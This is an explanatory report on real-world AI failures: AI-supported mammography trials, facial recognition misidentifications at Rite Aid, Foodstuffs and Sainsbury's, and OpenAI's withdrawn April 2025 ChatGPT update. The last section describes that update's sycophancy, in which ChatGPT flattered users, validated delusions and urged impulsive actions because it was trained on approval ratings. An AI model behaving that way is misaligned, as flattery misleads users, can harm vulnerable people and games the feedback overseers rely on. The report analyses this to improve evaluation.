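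This low average error rate could still hide a serious problem, because nearly all the women are healthy. As in the invented shops, a program that never flagged anybody would almost always be right, but here it would mislead radiologists about the women who have cancer. Reconciling the two findings therefore also requires evidence on interval cancers, which include those that radiologists missed after a falsely reassuring score. Automation bias may well have led radiologists to miss some cancers in the AI group that two unaided readers would have found. The trial suggests that any such losses did not outweigh the gains.

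The form of the AI's output may also have helped. MASAI's radiologists received a risk score and, after reading the images themselves, marks they could check by looking at the place indicated. In the experiment, the AI instead suggested an answer to the question the radiologist had to decide. Sánchez thinks AI assistance may work best when a clinician can easily check what it has flagged, but treats this as an untested hypothesis.

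A randomised trial of the whole workflow captures all these effects, whether or not anyone understands them, while an accuracy test of the software alone does not. Version 2 of the Epic sepsis model has been tested for accuracy in large studies, but not yet in a trial of this kind. Because MASAI tested everything together, it can't show how much of the benefit came from the scores, the marks or the way the programme assigned second readers. In two earlier studies, adding AI to the reading process detected only 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading. Hernström and colleagues suggest that differences in the software or in how radiologists used it may explain the smaller increase.

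### Limits of the Swedish result

MASAI took place in one region, with one make of mammography machine and one AI program. Swedish radiologists recall few women by international standards, so the same workflow might produce more false positives elsewhere. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, although up to 35% of the target population had an immigrant background. Only 2,173 participants had a history of breast cancer, and screening found 18 cancers among them, too few to compare the two groups.

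That last group may need separate testing. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* looked at women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, small markers that doctors leave in the breast. Of 18 interval cancers, which screening had missed, the tool had marked the right place on the earlier mammogram in only three. The figure is therefore not the tool's overall sensitivity, but it shows that the tool gave little help in the cases that most needed it.

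The same product may behave differently after an update. In the Norwegian comparison, version 2.1 of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% with the version used in MASAI. The share of interval cancers given the top score did not improve (44.5% against 45.0%). A hospital that upgrades might find more cancers, or the same ones with more confidence, but MASAI did not test version 2.1.

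Changes to other equipment can matter more. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a British regional programme in which a vendor's preset threshold led to a recall rate of 48.3%. Local calibration reduced the rate to 13.0%, but a software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled it, and the programme needed a separate threshold for each software version. Local validation before launch would have caught the problem with the preset threshold but not the effect of the upgrade, which calls for a new check whenever the machines change.

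The trial also does not show how regular use of AI affects radiologists' own skills, a concern raised by a study of colonoscopy. Because the same radiologists read for both groups, any loss of unaided skill could have lowered detection in the ordinary group and made AI look better by comparison. The results show no clear sign of this, as ordinary reading found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women among the first 80,033 participants and 5.0 in the full trial. But the trial recruited for 20 months, so it cannot rule out a slower decline.

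MASAI also did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Earlier detection could plausibly reduce deaths, but the trial's published analyses do not test whether AI-supported screening does so, or directly measure how much overdiagnosis it causes.

### Results from other screening programmes

Larger studies of routine screening had results similar in direction to MASAI's, but their designs were weaker. The Danish study, by Lauritzen and colleagues, compared screening before and after a programme introduced AI, and covered 270,974 women. Radiologists found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.5 without, while their reading workload fell by 36%. Sensitivity rose from 69.7% to 73.3% and specificity from 97.9% to 98.3%. Other things may have changed between the two periods, such as the women who attended or the skill of the readers.

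Germany's PRAIM study, which Ciurescu and colleagues include in their review, covered 463,094 women at 12 sites. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't. They chose whether to use the software, so those who did may have differed from those who didn't. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled PRAIM with four other non-randomised studies and found that AI-supported reading detected 22% more cancers, with a fairly narrow confidence interval of 8% to 37%. They warn that this precision doesn't make the result reliable, because a very large study can measure a biased difference precisely.

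*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the Scottish GEMINI study, which combined live use of a program called Mia with simulated workflows. Aberdeen Business News reported that the researchers compared 17 ways of using Mia on data from 10,889 women. In the best one, Mia replaced one of the two radiologists and also made an extra safety check, which raised detection by 10.4% and cut radiologists' workload by more than 30%. Picking the best of 17 options after seeing the results tends to overstate its benefit. Some of the researchers also worked for the company that makes Mia.

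The Scottish team had already seen the value of local testing. Gerald Lip, a radiologist who helped lead the work, said that Mia recommended recalling too many women at first but improved markedly after the team adjusted it to local conditions, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Grampian team pioneers breast screening Artificial Intelligence*.

A much larger British trial, EDITH, is under way. It will invite nearly 700,000 women to take part, and AI will check their scans alongside radiologists, according to BriefTea's *Cambridge trials AI as second reader for NHS breast screening*, a summary of a BBC report from November 2026. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

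## Facial recognition in shops: Rite Aid, a New Zealand trial and British supermarkets

The radiologists in the Swedish trial could study a woman's images before anyone contacted her. When face recognition software flags a shopper, the reviewer is usually a store manager or security guard, who has minutes to decide whether to confront the person.

Regulators said Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, did not enforce its own rules on photo quality and staff training. Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, ran a trial in 2024 with tighter rules while the country's privacy regulator monitored it. Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, is extending a system whose supplier advertises 99.98% accuracy. Sainsbury's staff ejected at least four innocent customers in 2026.

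### From a watchlist photo to a confrontation

The process begins with *enrolment*, when a shop adds someone's photograph to a watchlist. The photo may come from a security camera or an employee's phone, and staff usually note what the person allegedly did. People on the list need not have a criminal conviction. Fortune (2022) reported that Southern Co-op, an earlier British user of the technology, listed people the company itself had identified as offenders.

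Cameras then photograph every customer who comes in. The software converts each face into a set of measurements, compares them with those of each face on the watchlist, and scores how likely the two images are to show the same person. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the software alerts staff, often on a phone.

Staff have to compare the two images and decide whether the match is right. If it is, they then have to find that person in the shop. An innocent customer can be accused because the software matched the wrong face, because staff approached the wrong person after a correct match, or because the watchlist entry was false.

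### Rite Aid's photo rules and enrolment targets

Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, described how in a 2023 complaint. Rite Aid disputes the allegations and settled the case before any court ruled on them.

The company had a sensible data control for its watchlist. Enrolment photos were supposed to show an evenly lit face with both ears visible, a neutral expression and no glasses. One of its two vendors had warned that "without good quality photos, an enrollment is not useful". But staff regularly enrolled people using blurred or badly lit pictures, including photographs of a video monitor. An employee told the vendor that most images from the face recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night, when the cameras performed worst.

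Rite Aid also trained its store security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". This conflicted with the photo quality standard, because a guard who rejected a poor photo would have enrolled one fewer person. The watchlist grew to at least tens of thousands of people, and Rite Aid generally kept their images indefinitely.

An executive complained to the vendor that a single bad photo, uploaded earlier the same day, had already set off dozens of false alerts. The photo carried an instruction to contact the police.

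Rite Aid also did not test whether the software worked. The first vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy or responsibility for misidentification, but Rite Aid did not ask for test results. It ran a pilot in a few stores without measuring how many alerts were false. When it changed vendors, it again did not ask for evidence of accuracy, although the new vendor's alerts called each match only "PROBABLE" and advised discretion. An internal presentation that argued for expanding the programme after the pilot listed one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

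### What Rite Aid's staff had to go on

Rite Aid told employees to act on an alert only if they believed the match was accurate, so a person reviewed each one. The alert normally showed both photographs and an instruction but not the match score, so the employee could not tell a strong match from one that barely passed the threshold. For most people on the list, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

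Rite Aid's policy required one to two hours of training, but the company almost never checked that employees had received it. The training materials mostly covered how to use the app and add people to the watchlist. They did not teach employees how to compare two faces, and they mentioned false matches briefly or not at all.

As a second check, employees were instructed to call out the name on the watchlist entry before asking a customer to leave. By July 2020 most entries had no name, which made this impossible, and employees recorded thousands of cases in which they asked someone to leave based on a nameless entry. Even when they were instructed only to observe a customer or offer service after an alert, they recorded asking the customer to leave more often than observing.

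In one incident that Rite Aid investigated internally, the software matched a Black woman to a photo that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised the mistake. If the alert contained both photographs, as alerts generally did, employees should have been able to reject it at a glance. This seems to be automation bias, although the employees may not have looked at the photographs. In another case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

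The errors probably affected some racial groups more than others. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores that used face recognition were in areas where another group was the largest. Alerts were significantly more likely to have low scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false. Rite Aid never tested whether accuracy differed by race or sex.

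### Alerts that could not all be right

Over five days, one watchlist image produced more than 900 alerts at over 130 Rite Aid stores, from New York to Los Angeles and Seattle. Employees at several stores acted on the alerts, including by asking customers to leave. A guard in Philadelphia would have seen only the local alert, which might have looked plausible. Only someone who could see the alerts from every store could tell that one person could not plausibly have visited them all. Similarly, the bias in Optum's health-risk score was visible only across thousands of patients.

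Another image, uploaded in the Bronx in May 2020, produced more than 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of all alerts in that period. Over 99% of this image's alerts came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of them, and although every recorded outcome was "Bad Match", Rite Aid left the image on the watchlist.

The second vendor's software had a button for reporting such errors, and company policy required employees to record the outcome of every alert, but Rite Aid did not enforce this requirement either. Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees left about two-thirds of alerts without a recorded outcome, so the company could not calculate how often the system was wrong.

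Rite Aid could have found many of the errors without its employees' help. In the same months, more than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person. More than 2,000 alerts came so soon after an alert for the same person in a distant place that one individual could not plausibly have triggered both. The time and location of each alert would have been enough to identify these cases and suspend the photos behind them.

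### The settlement and Rite Aid's reply

Rite Aid agreed to stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years and to delete the images it had collected, along with any algorithms built from them, according to the FTC's announcement of the proposed order. Before it uses another automated biometric security system, it will need proof that the system is accurate. It must also shut the system down if it has reason to believe that inaccuracies contribute to a risk of harm, the FTC said in a summary for businesses.

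The company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. It described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of stores and said it had ended the pilot before the FTC began investigating. That description is hard to reconcile with eight years of use in what the FTC says were hundreds of stores. But the most detailed figures in the complaint cover only about the last eight months and may not be typical of the earlier years.

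### The Foodstuffs trial in New Zealand

Foodstuffs North Island tested facial recognition in 25 supermarkets from February to September 2024. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, who had recommended a trial, monitored it and ran an inquiry alongside it.

Foodstuffs limited the watchlist to people it held responsible for seriously harmful behaviour, particularly violence, and barred staff from adding anyone under 18. Stores did not share their lists. Two trained employees had to confirm each match before anyone acted on it.

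The cameras scanned 225,972,004 faces, including repeat visits, and the system deleted 99.999% of them within a minute, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner. The system raised 1,742 alerts, and staff confirmed 1,208 of them. Staff approached the wrong person nine times and asked two of those people to leave, according to a news report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

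The trial produced far fewer alerts per store than Rite Aid's programme. The 25 supermarkets averaged about 70 alerts each in seven months, or two to three a week. The figures for the Bronx photo imply that Rite Aid had more than 20,000 alerts in at most eleven weeks. The FTC described 130 stores as a majority of those using the technology, which suggests there were fewer than 260. If so, each averaged at least seven alerts a week. Different software and store sizes may explain part of the gap, but a short watchlist of serious cases also leaves staff with fewer alerts to check.

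In June 2025 the Commissioner, Michael Webster, found that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. His office called the technology effective at reducing harmful behaviour, especially serious violent incidents. The finding depended on the trial's safeguards, and Webster asked for further improvements before Foodstuffs made the system permanent or extended it. Warner's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that the finding was "not a green light" for other retailers.

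### How accurate was the New Zealand system?

Staff did not confirm 534 of the alerts. Some of these may have been correct matches that nobody could verify in time, so 534 is a rough upper estimate of the errors that staff stopped.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed alerts as a share of faces scanned | 534 ÷ 225,972,004 | 0.0002% |
| Unconfirmed alerts as a share of all alerts | 534 ÷ 1,742 | 31% |
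| Wrong approaches compared with confirmed matches | 9 ÷ 1,208 | 0.7% |

The first two rows differ so widely because very few customers are on the watchlist, as in the invented shops. The third row is closest to what matters to customers, though the rate per approach may be higher because staff did not necessarily approach everyone they had confirmed.

On the day the inquiry reported, news coverage said the benefits outweighed the concerns. Sagen responded in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for a civil liberties group, that the inquiry's own report showed serious accuracy problems. The 31% figure gives some support to this criticism of the software, but the criticism is less persuasive when applied to the whole process, because the second check seems to have stopped most of the bad alerts before they reached a customer.

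A stronger objection is that the errors may fall more heavily on some racial groups. While the Commissioner was still evaluating the trial, Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* criticised the company for continuing to use the system without gathering evidence on whether it discriminated by race. According to Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, questions about bias and the effects on Māori and Pacific people remained after the Commissioner's finding. Staff had wrongly ejected one woman from a supermarket in Rotorua, and she took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, arguing that the technology was discriminatory. Recording the ethnicity of nine people would not have produced a reliable error rate for each group, but a separate test of the software could have.

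The count of nine also includes only the known mistakes. A shopper who left quietly when asked, or whom staff followed around the store, might never have reported the incident.

### What Facewatch's 99.98% covers

Facewatch supplies face recognition to more than 125 British retailers, including B&M, Sports Direct and Home Bargains. Sainsbury's began testing it in two stores in September 2025. By July 2026 it had the system in 55 stores and planned to add it to up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury's ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026).

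Facewatch reports an accuracy of 99.98%. According to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter*, this figure covers two matching algorithms and a human verification stage, but not errors made after an alert reaches a shop worker's device, such as an employee confronting the wrong customer.

Even for the part it covers, the number means little unless we know what it is a percentage of. Facewatch sent retailers 297,433 alerts between January and June 2026. If 0.02% of these were wrong, there were about 60 false alerts in six months, which would be an excellent result. If 0.02% of scanned faces produced a false alert, the result would be terrible, because at that rate the New Zealand trial would have had about 45,000 false alerts, far more than the 1,742 alerts of any kind that it had.

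Facewatch gave another interpretation of the 0.02%, describing it as a tolerance band that further checks filter out before alerts reach staff, according to IBTimes UK's *Supermarket Chain Suspends Live Facial Recognition Scanners*. That would mean almost no false matches reach the shops, which is a stronger claim than the advertised one. Outsiders would need the test data to assess it.

The figure also doesn't measure whether the people on the watchlist did what the shops accuse them of. Staff at a B&M store in Cardiff accused a man of stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition* reports that the cause was a human mistake, not a false match, and notes that the industry sees the management of watchlists as a weak point. A former security guard has alleged that shops using Facewatch put innocent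 people on watchlists for "malicious reasons", according to Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026), a campaign group's summary of a Guardian report. This is one person's claim, but if such entries exist, software that matches faces perfectly would flag the innocent person every time.

### Four ejections from Sainsbury's

In January 2026, staff at the Sainsbury's branch in Elephant and Castle, London, surrounded a customer, Warren Rajah, in an aisle, took his shopping and escorted him out. Another customer had set off the facial recognition alert, and Facewatch later confirmed that Rajah was not in its database. Sainsbury's apologised, blamed human error and offered him a £75 voucher, according to The Independent's *Sainsbury's slammed after facial recognition error mistook customer for offender*.

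On 6 August, Matt Arnold was buying drinks and snacks for a comedy night at Sainsbury's East Dulwich branch. He had scanned the goods and a loyalty card at a self-service till and was waiting for someone to approve the alcohol when two managers came and refused to serve him because of an incident "earlier in the week". LBC's *Sainsbury's suspends facial recognition technology at south London branch* quotes the company blaming human error, "not the facial recognition technology". Arnold's behaviour was unusual enough for a shoplifter to justify checking the photograph again, though using a loyalty card did not prove that he had stolen nothing the day before.

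Arnold said that as he left he saw his face circled in red on an overhead screen. This seems to conflict with the companies' account that the alert correctly matched somebody else. The screen may circle any face that a camera detects, so what he saw doesn't prove a false match. But the companies' account rests on records that only they hold.

Sainsbury's paused the system at East Dulwich while it investigated and retrained staff, but did not change the timetable for other stores. TechRadar's *Sainsbury's 'dangerous' facial recognition is back, months after ejecting an innocent shopper* reported in October that live alerts had resumed at East Dulwich.

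Two more cases followed in other London branches. On 24 October, two employees at Canada Water told Oleh Sinkevych to leave and would not explain why. On 7 November, security guards in Bromley escorted out Monia Indge, a former teacher with terminal cancer, and the store banned her for life. Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026) reports both cases, along with Facewatch's response that its system had correctly flagged the people it was looking for.

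Sainsbury's had already given staff extra training after the January case, according to its statement in Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026). The training has not stopped the errors, but it may have lowered the error rate, since the number of stores with the system grew several times over during the year.

### Was the technology at fault?

The companies may well be right in a narrow sense. If the software matched the correct person each time, a better matching algorithm would not have helped Rajah, Arnold, Sinkevych or Indge. The distinction helps an engineer decide what to repair.

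It is much less useful as a reassurance to customers. After the August case, Sainsbury's told them that the system was 99.98% accurate and that "every match is reviewed by a trained manager". Human review was one of the two reasons the company gave for trusting the system, so when that review fails, part of the safeguard Sainsbury's described has failed, whichever company employs the person who made the mistake.

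The human step also depends on the software's design. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure* reports that alerts can stay on staff devices for up to an hour, and argues that the software and the staff response form a single security process. By the time an employee acts on an alert, the person who triggered it may have left, and the employee could approach the wrong customer. Facewatch and its customers could shorten that period, or require staff to compare the alert photo with the customer before speaking to them.

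By the companies' account, that last comparison seems to have been missing. A manager who reviews a match on a screen checks whether two photographs show the same face. Even if the match is correct, an employee can still approach the wrong customer. More reviewers would not necessarily prevent this, since two managers confronted Arnold, and two managers and a security guard surrounded Rajah. A second person helps only if they check separately, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires.

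During the year, Facewatch moved closer to accepting responsibility for the result, while still maintaining that the software had been right. In August it told the trade magazine Asian Trader that its technology was "not at fault". By late November it described the human check as an important safeguard and said "we share responsibility for making sure it works every time".

Nobody knows how often the whole process goes wrong. In May, Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, called three errors "extremely rare" against more than 500,000 alerts a year, but those were only the cases that journalists had put to the company. Big Brother Watch said that 21 innocent people wrongly flagged by shops had contacted it over the previous year. As with the insurance appeals, neither number is an error rate, because both include only people who came forward. A retailer could estimate the rate better by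 recording every approach and whether the person was the one in the photo. Sainsbury's already logs reported misidentifications, according to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facing Scrutiny Over 200-Store Facial Recognition Expansion After Misidentification Chaos*, so it could at least publish that count as a minimum.

The benefits are uncertain too. Sainsbury's says that theft, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell by 46% in its first two trial stores and that 92% of identified offenders did not return. These are the retailer's own figures from two shops, and offenders who stayed away may have gone to other shops. Police-recorded shoplifting in England and Wales fell by 4% in the year to March 2026, but the two measures are too different to show how much of the 46% fall was due to the cameras. Shop workers do face a real problem. The British Retail Consortium counts about 1,600 incidents of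 violence and abuse against them a day, up from 455 in 2019–20.

### Clearing one's name

When staff confuse a shopper with someone else, the watchlist contains nothing for the shopper to correct. Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition* reports that when Rajah asked why he had to leave, staff pointed to a poster and told him to contact Facewatch. Donaldson's (2026) *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store* reports that he had to send the company his passport and a photograph to establish that he was not in the database. Facewatch could then tell him only that it had no record of him, so the explanation had to come from the shop that had sent him away.

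Indge was directed to a QR code on a poster in the window, which led to Facewatch's website. She spent several days seeking an answer from the two companies, and Sainsbury's took ten days to apologise and offer a £150 voucher.

Customers of other chains describe similar trouble. TechRadar's *'Shaking from head to toe'* reports that staff at a Budgens shop told a woman to leave and said she had stolen meat the week before, though she had not been there for months. It found that people accused in this way have difficulty learning who was to blame. Big Brother Watch objects that shops can make such accusations without any standard of proof or any way to appeal. Its *Ex-police officer wrongly flagged as a shoplifter in shop using facial recognition* (2026) gives the example of Lavinia McIntyre, whom another Budgens shop wrongly told to leave.

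The FTC's order is one model for a stronger right of redress. If Rite Aid uses such a system again, it must notify people in writing when it adds them to a watchlist and when it acts against them because of an alert. It must also investigate complaints and answer them in writing. Written notice would let people challenge a false entry before a guard stops them, and would give someone like Indge a record of what the shop thought she had done.

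In Britain, shoppers who cannot resolve a complaint with the retailer can take it to the ICO, the data protection regulator, as Sinkevych has done. The ICO inspected Facewatch in 2023 and required no action because it accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate purpose for using people's data. That conclusion leaves open whether shops take enough care over whom they accuse. In May 2026 the ICO said it would publish further guidance for retailers.

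## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: testers' doubts outweighed by user ratings

Unlike a shopper whom staff eject by mistake, someone whom a chatbot flatters may not notice that anything is wrong and may simply enjoy the conversation. In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to ChatGPT even though some of its expert testers had said that the new version felt "slightly off". Users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company gave their approval more weight. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become too eager to please.

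Researchers call this fault *sycophancy*: telling users what pleases them instead of what is accurate or useful. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model exploits quirks in the people judging it, so that its answers look better without improving. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the updated ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had only recently recognised how many of them wanted deeply personal advice.

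### How user ratings became a reward

The update changed GPT-4o, the language model used in ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI trains each update in two stages. The model first learns from examples of ideal answers. Then, in *reinforcement learning*, it writes its own answers, OpenAI scores them with several *reward signals*, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Each signal has a weight that determines how much it counts when the signals disagree.

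The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are a proxy label for quality, just as spending was a proxy label for illness in Optum's risk score. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

The update also included changes involving fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

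An invented example shows how this can happen. A user shows a chatbot a business plan that will probably lose money. One possible answer points out the flaw and another praises the plan. The main reward signal gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. A second signal, based on user ratings, gives them 0.4 and 0.9, because people enjoy praise. The total reward for each answer is:

Total = (weight of main signal × main score) + (weight of ratings × ratings score)

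| Weight of main signal | Weight of ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

With a 30% weight on ratings, the frank answer still has the higher combined score, so an engineer who tested that change alone might see no problem. If another change then raises the weight to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher and training starts to favour flattery. The switch happens at 37.5%. The two answers and their scores on each signal are the same in every row, and the main signal's score is still higher for the frank answer.

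OpenAI did not give its real weights in the post-mortem. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that the company had apparently never used the ratings this way, despite collecting them for years (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as the post-mortem). But in its first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of its normal method. The new element was probably the separate reward signal, not the use of ratings.

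### What the four reviews found

OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways before launch. One was an *A/B test*, which gives some users the new version and compares their responses with those of users who have the old one.

| Review | What it examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Answers to fixed sets of prompts, covering maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
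| Expert spot checks | How the model behaved in conversation with experienced staff | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm that malicious users could do, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem mentioned in the post-mortem |
| Small A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these reviews included a specific test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company's researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of its launch process. Like Rite Aid with its standard for watchlist photos, OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy but did not check whether the product followed it.

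The safety tests had the clearest power to block a launch, but they mostly checked whether a model would refuse to give dangerous help to malicious users. A sycophantic model can instead harm someone who asks an innocent question, by agreeing that they should leave their job or stop trusting their family. OpenAI did test for some other kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to decide whether to launch.

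### Why the A/B test missed the fault

The A/B test measured user approval, which training had just rewarded, so it was not an independent check even though it used real people and real conversations. If the ratings scores in the invented example are the shares of users who give each answer a thumbs-up, switching from the frank answer to the flattering one would raise approval from 40% to 90%, and the new version would look like a great success in the test.

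A larger A/B test would have had the same weakness, because it would only have measured users' approval more precisely. Similarly, testing on more billing records would not have exposed the faulty label in Epic's first sepsis model. A better test of ChatGPT would have measured something other than approval, such as whether the model judged the same flawed business plan differently when the user said they loved it than when they said they doubted it.

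In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This would help with users who enjoy flattery at first and tire of it later. But some users never tire of it, and someone who returns every day because the chatbot endorses a delusion would count as a satisfied long-term user.

The company had already received feedback of this kind. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that in March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The emails were full of praise, but in hindsight they were a warning. According to The Decoder, a technology news site that summarised the investigation, the chatbot had been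 validating delusions and helping users try to contact ghosts.

But people do not always prefer flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Some received advice from an ordinary chatbot and others from one told to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

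This seems to conflict with OpenAI's A/B test, but the settings differed. The participants had a specific decision to make, and the researchers asked them specifically about usefulness. The sycophantic chatbot was also much more one-sided than commercial models, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want. Asking people whether an answer helped them decide could be a better test than asking whether they liked it, although nobody has shown that it would have caught the sycophancy in the April update.

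### Two accounts of the decision to launch

OpenAI's post-mortem presents the testers' warning as vague. It says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these subjective doubts, despite good results from the offline and A/B tests. It launched the update, which it later described as "the wrong call".

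The New York Times reported a much clearer warning. It interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. In The Decoder's summary of the findings, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone judged a version known internally as "HH" too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management approved it anyway because users in the A/B test had come back more often.

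In both accounts, experienced reviewers had doubts and user data outweighed them. If OpenAI's account is right, the testers sensed a problem but could not identify it, so they needed a better test. But if they identified the problem and lacked the authority to stop the launch, as the newspaper reported, a better test might have changed nothing. OpenAI had a reason to make the warning sound vague, while employees who had opposed the launch had a reason to make it sound clear.

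Willison considered this the biggest mistake of the launch, but the decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. OpenAI has not published how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about nearly every update, their doubts were weak evidence of a problem with this one.

OpenAI could have postponed the update to ask the testers what was bothering them and build a small test around their answers. The company itself expected the update to be "fairly subtle", so the delay would probably have done little harm.

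### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It then monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst of the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

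Altman admitted that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). OpenAI published its post-mortem on 2 May.

Monitoring after launch therefore worked much faster here than in the Epic and Rite Aid cases, where the problems lasted for years. A company that runs its own software can also restore an old version for everybody within a day. But The Decoder reported that the restored version was also sycophantic, so the rollback probably removed only the recent increase.

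### What OpenAI promised

The most important promise in the post-mortem was that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch. OpenAI listed hallucination (stating invented facts), deception, reliability and personality as examples. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". The company also said it would:

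- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process
- give spot checks by experts more weight in the final decision
- improve its offline tests and A/B tests
- let volunteers try some versions before launch
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

### Sycophancy scores since 2025

OpenAI later started testing for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with its next major model in August, compares the new models with the latest GPT-4o on a fixed set of messages. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in samples of real conversations from early A/B tests of the standard model, which it had not done in the April A/B test. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

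The comparison does not show how the withdrawn version would have scored, because the baseline was a later GPT-4o. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. That is a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, but it could let some go undetected, as happened in April. If the same grading method produced both the reward and the test results, training could remove the flattery that the method detects and leave subtler kinds. OpenAI does not state in the system card whether the two methods were separate.

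OpenAI later added evaluations for emotional reliance and mental health in an October 2025 addendum to the system card, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. For GPT-5.5 Instant, a 2026 model, OpenAI simulated long conversations and checked every answer, because some problems appear only after many exchanges. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it could be noise or a real decline too small for the test to confirm.

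Anthropic, a rival developer, also publishes sycophancy scores. Its model Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, and the earlier Opus 5 averaged 1.77, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). Each average came from about 4,000 automated investigations. Each company tested its own products, and their scores can't be compared because they use different scales.

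Independent measurements are less encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for whatever the participant was already inclined to do than against it. They sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, those models were about as sycophantic as theirs, with no clear trend over time. OpenAI's reported improvement could still be real, because one company can improve while the average stays level, and one-sided arguments are only one form of sycophancy. But the industry as a whole had not solved the problem by May 2026.

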